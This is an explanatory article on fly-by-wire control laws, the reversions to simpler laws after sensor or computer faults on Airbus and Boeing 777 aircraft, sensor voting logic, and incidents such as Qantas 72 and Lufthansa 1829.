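# Degraded control laws and reversion modes in fly-by-wire aircraft

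## What is a control law, and why does an aircraft need more than one?

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors convert the pilot's movements of a stick or column into electrical signals, and flight control computers use these signals to calculate how far to move each of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The control law is the rule the computers use for this calculation. Fly-by-wire airliners have several, ranging from a complex law that gives the pilot a lot of help to a simple one that gives very little. When sensors or computers fail, the aircraft switches to a simpler law, a change called a reversion. The pilot can still fly the aircraft afterward, but the same hand movement may have a different effect, and some safeguards against mishandling may be lost.

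### Some aerodynamics

The elevator, a hinged surface at the tail, pitches the nose up or down. The ailerons, near the wingtips, roll the aircraft by raising lift on one wing and lowering it on the other. The rudder, on the fin, swings the nose left or right, a motion called yaw. *Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that each of these works by changing the airflow around the surface it is attached to. Many aircraft also raise panels called spoilers on one wing to help with roll.

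Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the angle between the nose and the horizon. For example, when an aircraft sinks fast with its nose a little above the horizon, the air meets the wing from well below. Lift grows with angle of attack up to a critical value, which the FAA's *Aerodynamics of Flight* puts at roughly 16° to 20°, depending on the design. Beyond that angle the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from the top of the wing and lift drops sharply. A stalled wing still produces some lift, but too little to hold the aircraft up. A stall can happen at any airspeed and with the nose pointing in any direction.

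Speed comes in through the lift equation:

L = C_L × ½ρV² × S

Here L is lift, ρ the density of the air, V the airspeed and S the wing area. C_L, the lift coefficient, depends on the shape of the wing and its angle of attack. Lift is proportional to the square of V, so doubling the speed at the same angle of attack gives four times the lift. A slow aircraft therefore needs a large angle of attack to stay level. If the pilot holds altitude while the speed falls, the angle of attack rises steadily towards the critical angle.

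Load factor is lift divided by weight, expressed in g. It is 1 g in steady level flight and 2 g in a level turn at 60° of bank. Stalling speed rises with the square root of load factor, so an aircraft that stalls at 50 knots at 1 g will stall at 100 knots at 4 g.

Trim is the adjustment that lets an aircraft hold a flight condition without constant pressure on the controls. Most jet airliners trim in pitch by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, with a motor-driven screw.

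Static stability describes what an aircraft first does after a disturbance. With positive stability it starts back towards its original state, with neutral stability it stays where the disturbance left it, and with negative stability it moves further away. A conventional aircraft gets its stability in pitch from a slightly heavy nose and a tail that pushes down to balance it. If the aircraft slows, the tail pushes down less, so the nose drops and the speed builds up again without any control input. Some military aircraft are designed without natural stability and depend on their computers to stay controllable.

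### From cables to computers

Early aircraft used cables, rods and pulleys to connect the stick to the control surfaces. As aircraft grew larger and faster, the air loads became too heavy for pilots to move the surfaces unaided, so designers added hydraulic power. Each stick position still corresponded to a fixed surface position until fly-by-wire removed that constraint.

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris of Airbus, identifies Concorde's electrical flight control system as the first on a civil aircraft. It was an analogue system that copied the stick commands onto the control surfaces, added stabilising terms, and had a mechanical backup. Digital control began with a converted F-8 fighter, which the NASA pilot Gary Krier flew from Edwards Air Force Base on 25 May 1972. Its main flight control computer was of the type used on the Apollo lunar lander. The aircraft had no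 mechanical backup, but it had a second, analogue electronic system in case the first failed (Tomayko, 2000, *Computers Take Flight*). Digital control was expected to make aircraft smaller and lighter, since an aircraft stabilised by computers can have a smaller tail. Airbus used digital systems for the slats, flaps and spoilers of the A310 in the early 1980s, then put every control surface of the A320, which entered service in 1988, under electrical control. Boeing followed with the 777 in the 1990s.

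Fly-by-wire systems had several levels of control almost from the start. In the second phase of the F-8 programme, the pilot could choose separately for pitch, roll and yaw among three digital modes: direct control, control with added stability, and control in which the computers also shaped the response to the pilot's commands. A further setting bypassed the digital computers entirely. Sperry Flight Systems' *Description and Theory of Operation of the Computer By-Pass System* (1978) calls the change "downmoding". The bypass electronics continuously matched their output to that of the digital system so that the control surfaces would not jump during the changeover.

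The A320 made such steps necessary for airliners. On the A310, losing an electrical function gave the crew more work, which the designers could accept. On the A320, the electrical system moves everything, so Airbus designed it to remain available in all circumstances. Some control law must therefore always be running, even when the sensors that the best law needs have failed.

### What a control law computes

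Suppose a pilot in level flight pulls the stick back a quarter of its travel and holds it there. Under the simplest electrical law, which Airbus calls direct law, the elevator moves in proportion to the stick:

elevator angle = K × stick position

On Airbus aircraft, K changes with the setting of the flaps and slats, the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing. It does not adapt to every change of speed, although speed alters the effect of a given elevator angle. For illustration, if the pull adds 0.2 g at 150 knots, the lift equation implies that it adds about 0.8 g at 300 knots. The pilot has to compensate by using smaller movements at higher speed, as pilots of older aircraft always have.

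Normal law, the full Airbus law, makes the same pull a request for a load factor. Stripped to its core, the calculation is:

requested load factor = 1 g + k × stick position

The computers compare the request with the load factor that the aircraft's sensors measure, and they move the elevator until the two agree. If a quarter of the stick's travel commands an extra 0.4 g, the pilot gets about that much extra at both 150 and 300 knots, and the elevator moves roughly four times as far at the lower speed. Real laws include other terms, such as the rate at which the nose is rising, but this comparison distinguishes them from direct law.

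When the pilot releases the controls, normal law holds 1 g and adjusts the trim automatically, even as speed or flap setting changes, according to *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary. In direct law, the automatic trim stops and the pilot has to set the stabiliser by hand.

Automatic trim makes flying easier but can remove a natural defence against stalling. If the pilot raises the nose, centres the stick and adds no thrust, a conventional aircraft slows, drops its nose and recovers speed. Under a load-factor law, the computers trim that tendency away, so the nose stays up and the speed keeps falling. Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner*, a trade-press column, points out that this is why laws of this type come with stall protection. Near the stall, the Airbus stick commands angle of attack instead of load factor, up to a limit that it cannot exceed. A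 self-trimming law without its stall protection could therefore leave a pilot with less natural defence against a stall than an old aircraft with cables would, unless the designers provided a substitute for that protection.

Boeing chose a different pitch law for the 777, known as C*U. It includes speed in the calculation, so if the pilot moves the column and holds it there, the aircraft's speed eventually changes, according to the National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997). This is close to how a mechanically controlled aircraft behaves, as Boeing intended.

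On an Airbus, what the stick commands changes during a flight even when nothing has failed. On the ground, stick and elevator have a direct relationship, because a load-factor command makes little sense there. The load-factor law phases in after take-off. According to SKYbrary, a direct relationship returns below 100 feet on the way down, and at 50 feet the computers trim the nose slightly down so that the pilot has to ease the stick back, as in an older aircraft. Pilots expect these changes, which happen on every flight, but reversions after failures are rare and can happen at any point.

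### Autopilot, control law and envelope protection

Talk of "the automation" switching off runs together functions that can fail separately.

The autopilot takes over from the pilot the task of holding the aircraft level or on a set course. On the Airbus types that Traverse and colleagues describe, it has two computers of its own, which send orders to a separate group of five to seven flight control computers. Those computers apply the control law and move the surfaces. If the autopilot disconnects, the pilot gives the orders instead, but the disconnection does not by itself change the control law. A pilot who takes over by hand in normal law is still flying through computers that trim the aircraft and hold its path.

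Envelope protection helps keep an aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles of attack, attitudes and loads within which it stays controllable and its structure safe. On Airbus aircraft the protections are part of normal law, in which the computers add protection orders to the pilot's own. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the angle of attack stops increasing at its permitted maximum. Normal law also limits pitch to 30° nose up and 15° nose down, and bank to 67°. The 777 instead makes its controls harder to move near a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

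Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. The figure compares generations that also differ in their engines, displays and warning systems, so it cannot show how much the protections contributed.

An aircraft can lose one of the three functions and keep others. When the high angle-of-attack protection on an A330 activates, it disconnects the autopilot, but normal law and the protection itself keep working. Traverse and colleagues explain that if an Airbus has only one of its three main sensor units left, the stick still commands load factor, but warnings replace the protections. Some failures move the aircraft from normal law to alternate law, the intermediate Airbus law, which keeps load-factor protection and in certain cases the autopilot. Other losses always occur together. Direct law has no protections, and the autopilot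 never works in it. On the 777, any reversion from the normal mode makes the autopilot unavailable, so crews always have to deal with a change in handling and a return to manual flying at the same time.

### Why a lost input means a simpler law

A control law can be only as good as the measurements it uses. The flight control computers use the positions of the pilot's controls, control surfaces, flaps and slats, and whether the aircraft is on the ground. They also use air data, such as airspeed and altitude, from pressure probes and other sensors on the outside of the aircraft, and inertial data, which are accelerations and rotations measured by instruments inside it. On Airbus aircraft, three air data inertial reference units combine the air and inertial measurements.

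Each part of normal law depends on some of this. To deliver a load factor, the computers must measure the aircraft's current one. They also need the airspeed, because it determines how strongly to correct an error. In the example above, a degree of elevator has four times as much effect at 300 knots as at 150, so a computer using the lower figure at the higher speed would overcorrect about fourfold. Stall protection needs the angle of attack. When one of these measurements becomes unreliable, so does any function that depends on it, and designers prefer to remove the function. Direct law needs only the positions of the stick, the surfaces, and the flaps and slats, which is why Airbus falls back on it when all three air data inertial units are lost. Traverse and colleagues also describe having a simple law of this kind take over if the aircraft's measured state is far outside the certified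 envelope.

Most reversions are automatic, though a crew can sometimes choose one. The 777 has a switch that disconnects its primary flight computers and puts the aircraft in direct mode, Boeing's counterpart to direct law.

Flight control computers can deal with a missing input more easily than a wrong one. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send intermittent false values. Two minutes later, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *In-flight upset* (2011), spikes in the angle-of-attack data led the flight control computers to pitch the aircraft down to correct a high angle of attack that did not exist.

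## What does the aircraft lose at each step down?

The Airbus A330 is a good example because accident investigators have documented its control laws in detail. It has three primary flight control computers and two secondary ones, and according to SKYbrary any one of the five can fly the aircraft in direct law. The A320 uses seven computers, and some of its steps down are different.

The table describes the A330. It combines SKYbrary's account with BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' report on Air France 447, and with Albright (2015), who summarises an Airbus training manual for the A330 and A340.

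| Law | Typical triggers | Stick in pitch commands | Stick in roll commands | Pitch trim | Protections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None needed; survives most single failures | Load factor | Rate of roll | Automatic | Angle of attack, speed, load factor, pitch attitude, bank |
| Alternate 1 | Some stabiliser faults, an elevator fault, loss of flap or slat position sensors | Load factor | Rate of roll | Usually automatic | Load factor, bank |
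| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air data or two inertial references, all spoilers faulty, both engines out | Load factor | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Usually automatic | Load factor |
| Direct | Loss of all three inertial references or all three primary computers, faults in both elevators | Position of elevators | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Manual | None |
| Mechanical backup | Temporary loss of all electrical power or all flight control computers | Nothing; the trim wheel moves the stabiliser | Nothing; the pedals move the rudder | Manual | None |

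### Normal law

Moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate, and centring it holds the current bank angle, up to 33°. Beyond 33° the automatic trim stops, so the pilot has to pull back to keep the nose up, and releasing the stick lets the aircraft roll back to 33°. The 67° bank limit is set by structural strength. The load factor in a level turn is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, which at 67° is about 2.5 g, the most the aircraft is allowed with its flaps and slats retracted.

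Stall protection acts in stages. Suppose an A330 is flying level with its engines at idle and autothrust (the system that sets engine power) off. As the speed falls, the computers keep trimming until the angle of attack reaches a threshold called alpha prot. If the pilot then leaves the stick alone, the aircraft descends gently at that angle. If the pilot keeps pulling, a function called alpha floor normally commands full thrust. Even if the pilot overrides the thrust and holds the stick fully back, the angle of attack stops at alpha max, just short of the stall.

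When the aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed, the computers add a nose-up demand of up to 1.75 g. They also reduce the pilot's ability to push the nose down, until at about 16 knots above that speed pushing the stick forward has no further effect.

Airbus states that these protections survive any single system failure. SKYbrary's list of triggers for alternate law does not quite fit this, since it includes a fault in one elevator or one air data reference. Investigators' accounts of the A330 support Airbus on the air data fault, because they describe the computers dropping one bad source and staying in normal law.

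### Alternate law

Some double failures, such as the loss of two hydraulic systems, put the aircraft in alternate law. It handles much as before in pitch, because the stick still commands load factor. The pilot may notice little difference until the aircraft gets slow.

In alternate law, a stall warning replaces the limit on angle of attack and alpha floor no longer adds thrust, so the pilot has to recover from a stall as in a conventional aircraft. In alternate 1, the computers add a nose-down demand at low speed, but they base it on airspeed, so it doesn't help when the airspeed data has failed. An overspeed warning replaces the high-speed protection. The aircraft also loses its pitch attitude limits but keeps load factor protection.

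Alternate 2 also changes roll control. Moving the stick sideways now directly sets the positions of the ailerons and spoilers, while fore-and-aft inputs still go through a computed control law. The bank limit is gone, and the aircraft feels very sensitive in roll.

These reversions still happen in airline service. On 6 July 2026, a British Airways A320 flying from Düsseldorf to Heathrow went into alternate law after an air data failure, and the crew received two stall warnings before landing safely, according to MiGFlug's *A Sensor Failure Stripped an A320's Stall Protection*.

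A pilot cannot always tell from the name of the control law which functions still work. After the Qantas A330 pitched down off Western Australia in 2008, it was in alternate law but had no automatic trim, which is normally lost only in direct law. *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008* attributes the loss to the particular sequence of fault messages from one of the primary computers.

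### Direct law and mechanical backup

In direct law an A330 handles like a conventional aircraft. Its controls are very powerful at high speed, according to Albright's manual. Adding thrust pushes the nose up and reducing it lets the nose drop. The computers no longer cancel these effects, so the pilot has to counter them and then retrim with the wheel. Stall and overspeed warnings still sound. The yaw damper still steadies the nose from side to side and helps a little in turns.

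Mechanical backup is for the minutes after a total loss of electrical power or flight control computers. The pilot turns the trim wheel to tilt the stabiliser and uses the pedals to move the rudder. The rudder yaws the aircraft and, after a short delay, also rolls it, so the procedure in the manual is to make a small input and wait for the response before making another. Airbus intends mechanical backup only for holding a stable path while the crew restores a control law, not for flying an approach and landing.

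### Landing gear and extreme attitudes

An A320 in alternate law usually changes to direct law when the crew lowers the landing gear. In *A330*, Cripple, a contributor to the pilots' forum PPRuNe, explains that the A320's alternate law has no flare mode, the pitch law that normally takes over in the last seconds before touchdown. A load-factor law would make it awkward to raise the nose for landing, so the designers used the gear lever to trigger direct law, which lets the pilot flare as in a conventional aircraft. The crew loses automatic trim for the rest of the approach but has some time to get used to the new handling before they need it near the ground.

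The A330 keeps a flare mode in alternate law, so its pitch control becomes direct only at 100 feet. The A320 and A330 differ in the same way if both radio altimeters fail, because the computers use them to determine when to begin the flare. Lowering the gear then puts an A320 in direct law, while an A330 enters flare mode, with direct pitch control and normal roll control.

Reversion logic may differ even among A320s. A reply to olirindis (2016) in *A320 ALT-DCT LAW* mentions newer aircraft that have a flare law in alternate law and do not necessarily change to direct law. In *A320 landing in Alternate Law*, dream747 (2014) had noticed that the manual for certain serial numbers no longer listed direct law at gear extension after some failures. Forum posts are weak evidence on their own, but these two agree, and they suggest that pilots moving between A320s may meet different logic.

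A separate abnormal-attitude law applies when the aircraft is far outside the normal envelope, for example with more than 125° of bank. The BEA describes the A330's version as alternate 2 with maximum roll authority and no automatic trim. It is meant to let the crew return to a normal attitude without the computers resisting or trimming against them. Some of its triggers depend on air data, so when the flight control computers have rejected all three air data sources, as they did on Air France 447, only inertial measurements such as bank angle can trigger it. None of these triggered it on that flight.

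### An A330 loses its air data

Each of the A330's three air data inertial reference units has an air data part and an inertial part, and either can stop working without the other. In the following example, the air data parts stop working one at a time. The thresholds come from the ATSB's *Airspeed indication failure on take-off involving Airbus A330, 9M-MTK* (2022), and the speeds are invented.

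The aircraft is in cruise with its three airspeed sources reading 270, 271 and 272 knots. The flight control computers use the median, 271. Source 1 then develops a fault and its reading falls to 240 knots. The median of 240, 271 and 272 is still 271, so the error does not affect the control law. Once source 1 has been more than 16 knots from the median for ten seconds, the computers reject it and use the average of the other two, 271.5 knots. The aircraft has lost its spare airspeed source, but it is still in normal law with every protection, and the autopilot can stay engaged.

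Now source 2 starts to drop as well. The computers are averaging only two sources, so the error pulls the average down. When source 2 reads just under 256 knots, the average is about 8 knots too low and the gap between the two sources exceeds 16 knots. If the gap stays that wide for one second, the computers reject both sources, because they have no third source to show which is wrong. The aircraft goes into alternate 2, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnect because they need at least two valid sources.

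Source 3 was correct all along, and the crew can still display it, but the flight controls no longer use it, so the second failure has in effect removed two sources from the control law. If source 2 had failed outright, or the crew had switched it off, one source would have remained, but the flight controls would still have been in alternate law.

When source 3 fails as well, the crew's instruments lose more than the control law, which has already lost most of its functions. On 18 July 2018, a Malaysia Airlines A330 took off from Brisbane with covers on all three pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight computers treat angle of attack as invalid when airspeed is below 60 knots, so the blocked probes also disabled the angle-of-attack data, although nothing was wrong with those sensors. The computers rejected all three air data sources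 at lift-off, and the aircraft went into alternate law.

The crew climbed to about 11,000 feet, worked through the procedure and switched off all three air data references. There was no procedure for switching them back on in flight. On this aircraft, switching them off brought up a backup speed scale, an optional display that uses angle of attack to show whether the aircraft is too fast or too slow. The ATSB found that the display greatly reduced the crew's workload. But switching off the references also meant that the crew had to control cabin pressure by hand, could not use the speed brakes and had to lower the landing gear by gravity. They had no nosewheel steering after landing, so a tug had to tow the aircraft off the runway.

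When the computers rejected all three air data sources on the Malaysia Airlines take-off and Air France 447, the aircraft stayed in alternate law. For Air France 447, the BEA checked this by recalculating the elevator and stabiliser movements from the pilots' inputs, and the results matched the flight recorder to the end of the flight. Albright's training manual, however, gives the failure of all three air data references as an example of what triggers direct law. The example may refer to internal faults in the units, which the computers could treat differently from data they have rejected. The manual also covers two aircraft types in one short passage, so the recorded flights are the better guide to a loss of airspeed on an A330. Losing all three inertial references does trigger direct law, though.

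### Which reversions last

Ice can block several probes within seconds, much faster than in the example, so the A330 has a second test. If the voted airspeed (the median or average in use) falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the aircraft immediately enters alternate law. Ten seconds later, the computers compare the voted airspeed with its value before the drop. If the difference is less than 50 knots, they restore normal law. Otherwise, the aircraft stays in alternate law for the rest of the flight.

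A Jetstar A330 failed the second half of that test on 28 October 2009. It was at 39,000 feet, south of Guam, when the captain's airspeed reading fell from about 250 knots to about 50 and recovered within five seconds. One bad reading cannot pull down a median of three, so at least one other source must have dropped too. The ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed indication 710 km south of Guam* (2011) concludes that the median was still at least 50 knots low ten seconds after the reversion, although the captain's reading had recovered by then. The crew re-engaged an autopilot 16 seconds after the first disconnection, but the full protections stayed off for the remaining four hours and forty minutes of the flight.

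Other crews got normal law back. A Northwest A330 lost its autopilot and went into alternate law in cloud near Japan in June 2009, but both the autopilot and normal law returned in about a minute, according to a US investigators' report reposted in the forum thread *AF447*. An Etihad A330 regained normal law only briefly when it took off from Brisbane in 2013 with one air data reference switched off and a wasp nest in the captain's pitot probe. The ATSB's *Air data system failure involving Airbus A330-243, A6-EYJ, near Brisbane Airport, Queensland* records eight seconds of alternate law, four of normal law, and then alternate law until landing.

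Making alternate law permanent after a failed check prevents the handling from changing each time the probes freeze and thaw. But a fault lasting seconds can then leave the aircraft without stall protection for hours.

The crew can sometimes restore a higher law. The A340 drops to direct law when its inertial references disagree and the computers cannot resolve the disagreement. Training slides in SmartCockpit's *A340 IR Discrepancy* show the crew switching off the faulty unit and resetting the primary computers, which restores alternate law.

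### The Boeing 777

The Boeing 777 splits flight control between two kinds of computer. Four actuator control electronics units, mainly analogue, read the positions of the pilots' controls and drive the actuators that move the surfaces. Three digital primary flight computers calculate the control laws. In normal mode, the control electronics send the pilot's input to the primary computers, which calculate the surface commands and send them back. Each primary computer contains three identical processing lanes, making nine in all. An airline may dispatch the aircraft for a day with one whole primary computer out of action, according to *Boeing B-777*, a chapter by a Boeing engineer (Bartley, 2001).

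The aircraft goes into secondary mode when the primary computers still work but have lost information that normal mode requires, for example after a total loss of air data. The computers then use simpler calculations, and the aircraft loses the autopilot, envelope protection, yaw damping and thrust asymmetry compensation, which applies rudder automatically if one engine fails. The elevator and rudder also become more sensitive at some speeds. Bartley writes that the 777 can fly for a long time in secondary mode, but an airline is not allowed to dispatch it that way.

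Direct mode bypasses the primary computers, and the control electronics convert the positions of the column, wheel and pedals directly into surface positions. The aircraft enters this mode automatically if all three primary computers fail or the data links to them are lost, and after some faults in the control electronics. The crew can also select it with a switch on the overhead panel. If the electrical system shuts down completely, cables still connect the cockpit to the stabiliser and one pair of spoilers, which is enough for straight and level flight.

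A 777 can drop straight from normal to direct mode, skipping secondary mode. The FAA (2004) issued an airworthiness directive after one primary computer reset itself during a Boeing test flight of a 777-300ER. Boeing then reproduced single, double and triple resets in laboratory simulations of take-offs and landings. A triple reset forces the drop to direct mode.

The 777 handles in direct mode much as it does in secondary mode, so the pilot loses most of what can be lost at the first step. An Airbus spreads the loss over more steps, and the first can leave the pitch handling almost unchanged. The Airbus transition is gentler, but the crew has more combinations to learn and can more easily overlook a change they cannot feel.

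### Hard and soft limits

Bartley distinguishes envelope limiting, which stops a pilot from commanding anything beyond a set boundary, from envelope protection, which only discourages it. Airbus's normal law has hard limits, which fit Bartley's definition of limiting even though Airbus calls them protections. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. The wheel or column grows heavier near a limit, but pilots can still force their way past it.

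Airbus argues that a hard limit lets pilots use an aircraft's full performance without fear of breaking or stalling it. The manual that Albright summarises gives the example of a sudden warning of high ground ahead. Airline pilots do not usually fly by load factor, and in an emergency they tend to pull hesitantly at first and then too hard. On an Airbus in normal law, they can pull the stick fully back at once, and the aircraft reaches its maximum permitted load factor as quickly as possible. If the pilot keeps pulling, the angle-of-attack protection takes over before the wing stalls.

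Boeing justifies its approach by appealing to pilots' authority and past experience. Its designers wanted the controls to alert pilots when they were leaving the normal envelope, but still let them do so if they judged it necessary. For the same reasons, Boeing kept a conventional column and wheel. The two pilots' controls are linked, so their inputs cannot conflict. The autopilot also moves the controls, so the crew can see what it is doing. Bartley says that pilots can therefore move to the 777 from a more conventional jet without specialised training in its controls.

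A hard limit can act on false data. Pen Test Partners, a security firm, recounts a flight on which an Airbus's voting system had discarded the one valid angle-of-attack reading. The crew had to hold the stick well back to keep the aircraft from descending. They stopped the unwanted command only by switching off two air data references, which forced the aircraft into alternate law. A 777 crew can disconnect the primary computers with a single switch, and can overpower a false limit in the meantime. But a frightened pilot who is pulling hard for no good reason can also overpower a soft limit, and Airbus designed its hard limits for that situation. Both makers argue from design, and neither offers a comparison of hard and soft limits on otherwise similar aircraft.

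The choice also affects how dangerous a reversion can be. Airbus pilots are taught to pull the stick fully back to avoid high ground ahead, which is safe in normal law but can stall the aircraft in alternate law. A 777 pilot has no such guarantee even in normal mode, but the column does get heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall. In secondary mode it doesn't, so pilots who rely on that feel lose a warning.

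## How do the computers decide that something has failed?

A flight control computer has to infer a fault from disagreement, either between sensors or between computers. Its sensors are its only source for airspeed and angle of attack, so it cannot check their readings against the actual values.

Faults are easiest to handle when a unit detects them in itself. Each air data inertial reference unit on an A330 runs its own tests and labels every value it sends as valid or invalid, and other computers ignore the invalid ones. Wrong values labelled valid are harder to catch. The ATSB explains the A330's defences against them in its report on the 2008 Qantas accident.

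### The checks

The primary flight control computers compare the three units' values for each quantity, and for most quantities they use the median, which a single bad reading cannot shift much.

Each flight control computer also checks itself. It has two channels, each with its own processor, power supply and memory. The command channel calculates the orders for the control surfaces, and the monitor channel repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the results differ, the whole computer stops operating and another takes over. If an elevator is not where the monitor channel calculates it should be, the computer gives up only its control of the elevators, and does so much sooner. Control of the elevators can pass through four computers in turn.

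Identical computers could all make the same mistake, so Airbus gave the primary and secondary computers different hardware and software. Separate teams wrote the software for the command and monitor channels. Both teams worked from the same specification, so comparing the two channels can expose a programming error but not a flaw in the specification.

Healthy sensors and channels often disagree briefly, so each comparison has a timer. The A330's primary computers compare angle-of-attack values 25 times a second, but they reject a source only after it has been too far from the median for more than one second, or ten seconds for airspeed. The autopilot's computers make their own comparison and wait only 0.45 seconds, so the autopilot may disconnect before the flight control computers have rejected anything.

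Once the timer runs out, the primary computers stop using the air data or inertial part of that unit for the rest of the flight. This rejection triggers no warning or caution message, so the crew may not know that the aircraft has lost a spare.

### Two votes

Suppose an A330's three airspeed sources read 272, 270 and 271 knots. Ice then blocks the second probe, and its reading drops to 90. The median is still 271, while the average would have fallen to 211. Ten seconds later, the computers reject the second source.

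The median had already kept the bad reading out of the control law, so the rejection mainly protects against the next failure. If the first source now fell to 95 knots and the second still had a vote, the median of 95, 90 and 271 would be 95, and the two blocked probes would outvote the good one. With the second source already rejected, the computers would have only 95 and 271 to compare, so they would revert to alternate law.

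The vote gives the wrong answer when two sources fail together and agree. An angle-of-attack sensor has a small vane outside the fuselage that lines up with the airflow. Suppose vanes 1 and 2 freeze at 4.2° and 4.6° while vane 3 correctly reads 2°. The median is 4.2°. The frozen vanes differ from it by 0° and 0.4° and the healthy vane by 2.2°, so if any vane crosses the threshold, it will be the healthy one. Comparing each vane with the average, 3.6°, would single out the same vane.

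### Lufthansa 1829

The two frozen values in that example come from a Lufthansa A321 that took off from Bilbao in rain on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, describes how two of the aircraft's three vanes froze during the climb, at an outside temperature of about −35°C.

The frozen readings did no harm at first. But alpha prot, the angle of attack at which stall protection begins, falls as an aircraft's Mach number rises, and the A321 was accelerating. At Mach 0.675, alpha prot had fallen to 4.2°, while the computers were still using an angle of attack of about 4.5°. The pilots saw the band that marks alpha prot on the speed scale rise unusually fast. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection activated and pushed the nose down.

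The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet. From then on, the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level.

Vane 3 was working throughout, but the A321's computers use vanes 1 and 2 for their calculations as long as they accept both. About a minute after the pitch-down began, the computers rejected vane 3 because its readings differed from those of the other two.

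The crew found no applicable procedure and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians. The pilots switched off air data reference 3, which made no difference because the computers had already rejected it. The technicians had received the three angle-of-attack values in an automatic message and eventually suggested that vanes 1 and 2 had frozen. About 55 minutes after the pitch-down, the crew switched off reference 2. That left one accepted source, so the aircraft went into alternate law and the stall protection stopped. The pilots no longer had to pull back, and the automatic trim and autopilot worked again.

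Pen Test Partners says the crew switched off two references on what appears to be the same flight. The BFU's timeline shows why switching off one was enough.

A month later, Airbus warned operators that blocked vanes could cause the nose to pitch down even with the stick pulled fully back, and told crews to switch off two of the three air data references if this happened. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory the next day. The FAA later ordered airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors.

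According to the ATSB, Airbus recognised while developing the A330 and A340 that if two angle-of-attack values failed in the same way, the computers would reject the correct one. It judged a simultaneous failure "extremely improbable", which in certification guidance means less than once in a billion flight hours.

Such estimates depend heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose each vane freezes once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, two particular vanes will both freeze in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one freezing in a hundred has a cause that also affects the other vane, both will freeze in the same hour about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Vanes of the same design, flying through the same cold, wet air, could easily freeze from the same cause. The Flight Safety Foundation describes another case, XL Airways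 888T, in which water from rinsing the aircraft froze in two sensors. Raab and Fezans (2024), in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, conclude that duplicating hardware does not adequately protect against failures of this kind.

### Qantas 72

On the Qantas A330 that pitched down off Western Australia in 2008, only one of the three air data units was sending false angle-of-attack values. A median would have excluded them, but the A330 did not use the median for angle of attack because of where its three vanes are placed. One is on the left of the fuselage, and the other two are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two on the right can both be wrong by a similar amount, and the median would then be one of their wrong values.

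Airbus therefore had the computers use the average of values 1 and 2, and limited how fast the result could change. If either value differed too much from the median of all three, the computers held the last good result for 1.2 seconds. They then took one new average without limiting its rate of change or comparing it with the third value, so a false value present at that moment would be included unchecked.

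Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation, as the ATSB reports:

| Time from first spike | Value 1 | Value 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | False spike, lasting less than a second | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, a second spike | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

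The averaging made the false value more plausible. An angle above 30° would have put the aircraft into alternate law, but 26° was within the accepted range. The stall protection moved the elevators 4° nose-down. Another function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sticks had no effect on pitch. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, most of the passengers because they were standing or had their seat belts unfastened.

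No spike lasted a full second, so the computers never rejected the unit. The aircraft was still in normal law when it pitched down again less than three minutes later.

The spikes finally triggered a reversion as a side effect, because the command and monitor channels take their sensor readings at slightly different times and so briefly received different angles of attack. Their calculations disagreed for long enough to disable functions in all three primary computers. None of the three could then run normal law, so the aircraft went into alternate law during the second pitch-down. The elevator moved less this time because stall protection no longer contributed.

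The ATSB concluded that the faulty unit had probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another. It could not establish what triggered the error and had too little evidence to tell whether a high-energy particle had struck the electronics. The unit had malfunctioned in the same way in 2006, but ground tests found no fault and it went back into service. Airbus redesigned the angle-of-attack calculation after the accident.

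### Malaysia Airlines 124

The Boeing 777 has one main air data inertial reference unit with built-in spare parts, including six accelerometers and six gyroscopes. A separate backup unit has its own sensors. The main unit can exclude a failed part and keep working, which lets airlines postpone repairs. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) describes one such unit in which a part that had failed four years earlier came back into use.

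An accelerometer in a Malaysia Airlines 777 failed in June 2001. Most failed accelerometers output zero, but this one could still produce large false values. The aircraft's inertial reference unit excluded it and recorded the failure, but a software error kept the unit from checking that record when it restarted. On 1 August 2005, as flight 124 climbed away from Perth, a second accelerometer failed, and the software excluded it and began using the first one again.

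The airspeed display showed the aircraft close to its overspeed limit and its stall speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed from 38,000 to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle then added thrust. The captain pulled the levers back to idle, but the nose rose again and the aircraft climbed another 2,000 feet. The crew flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely.

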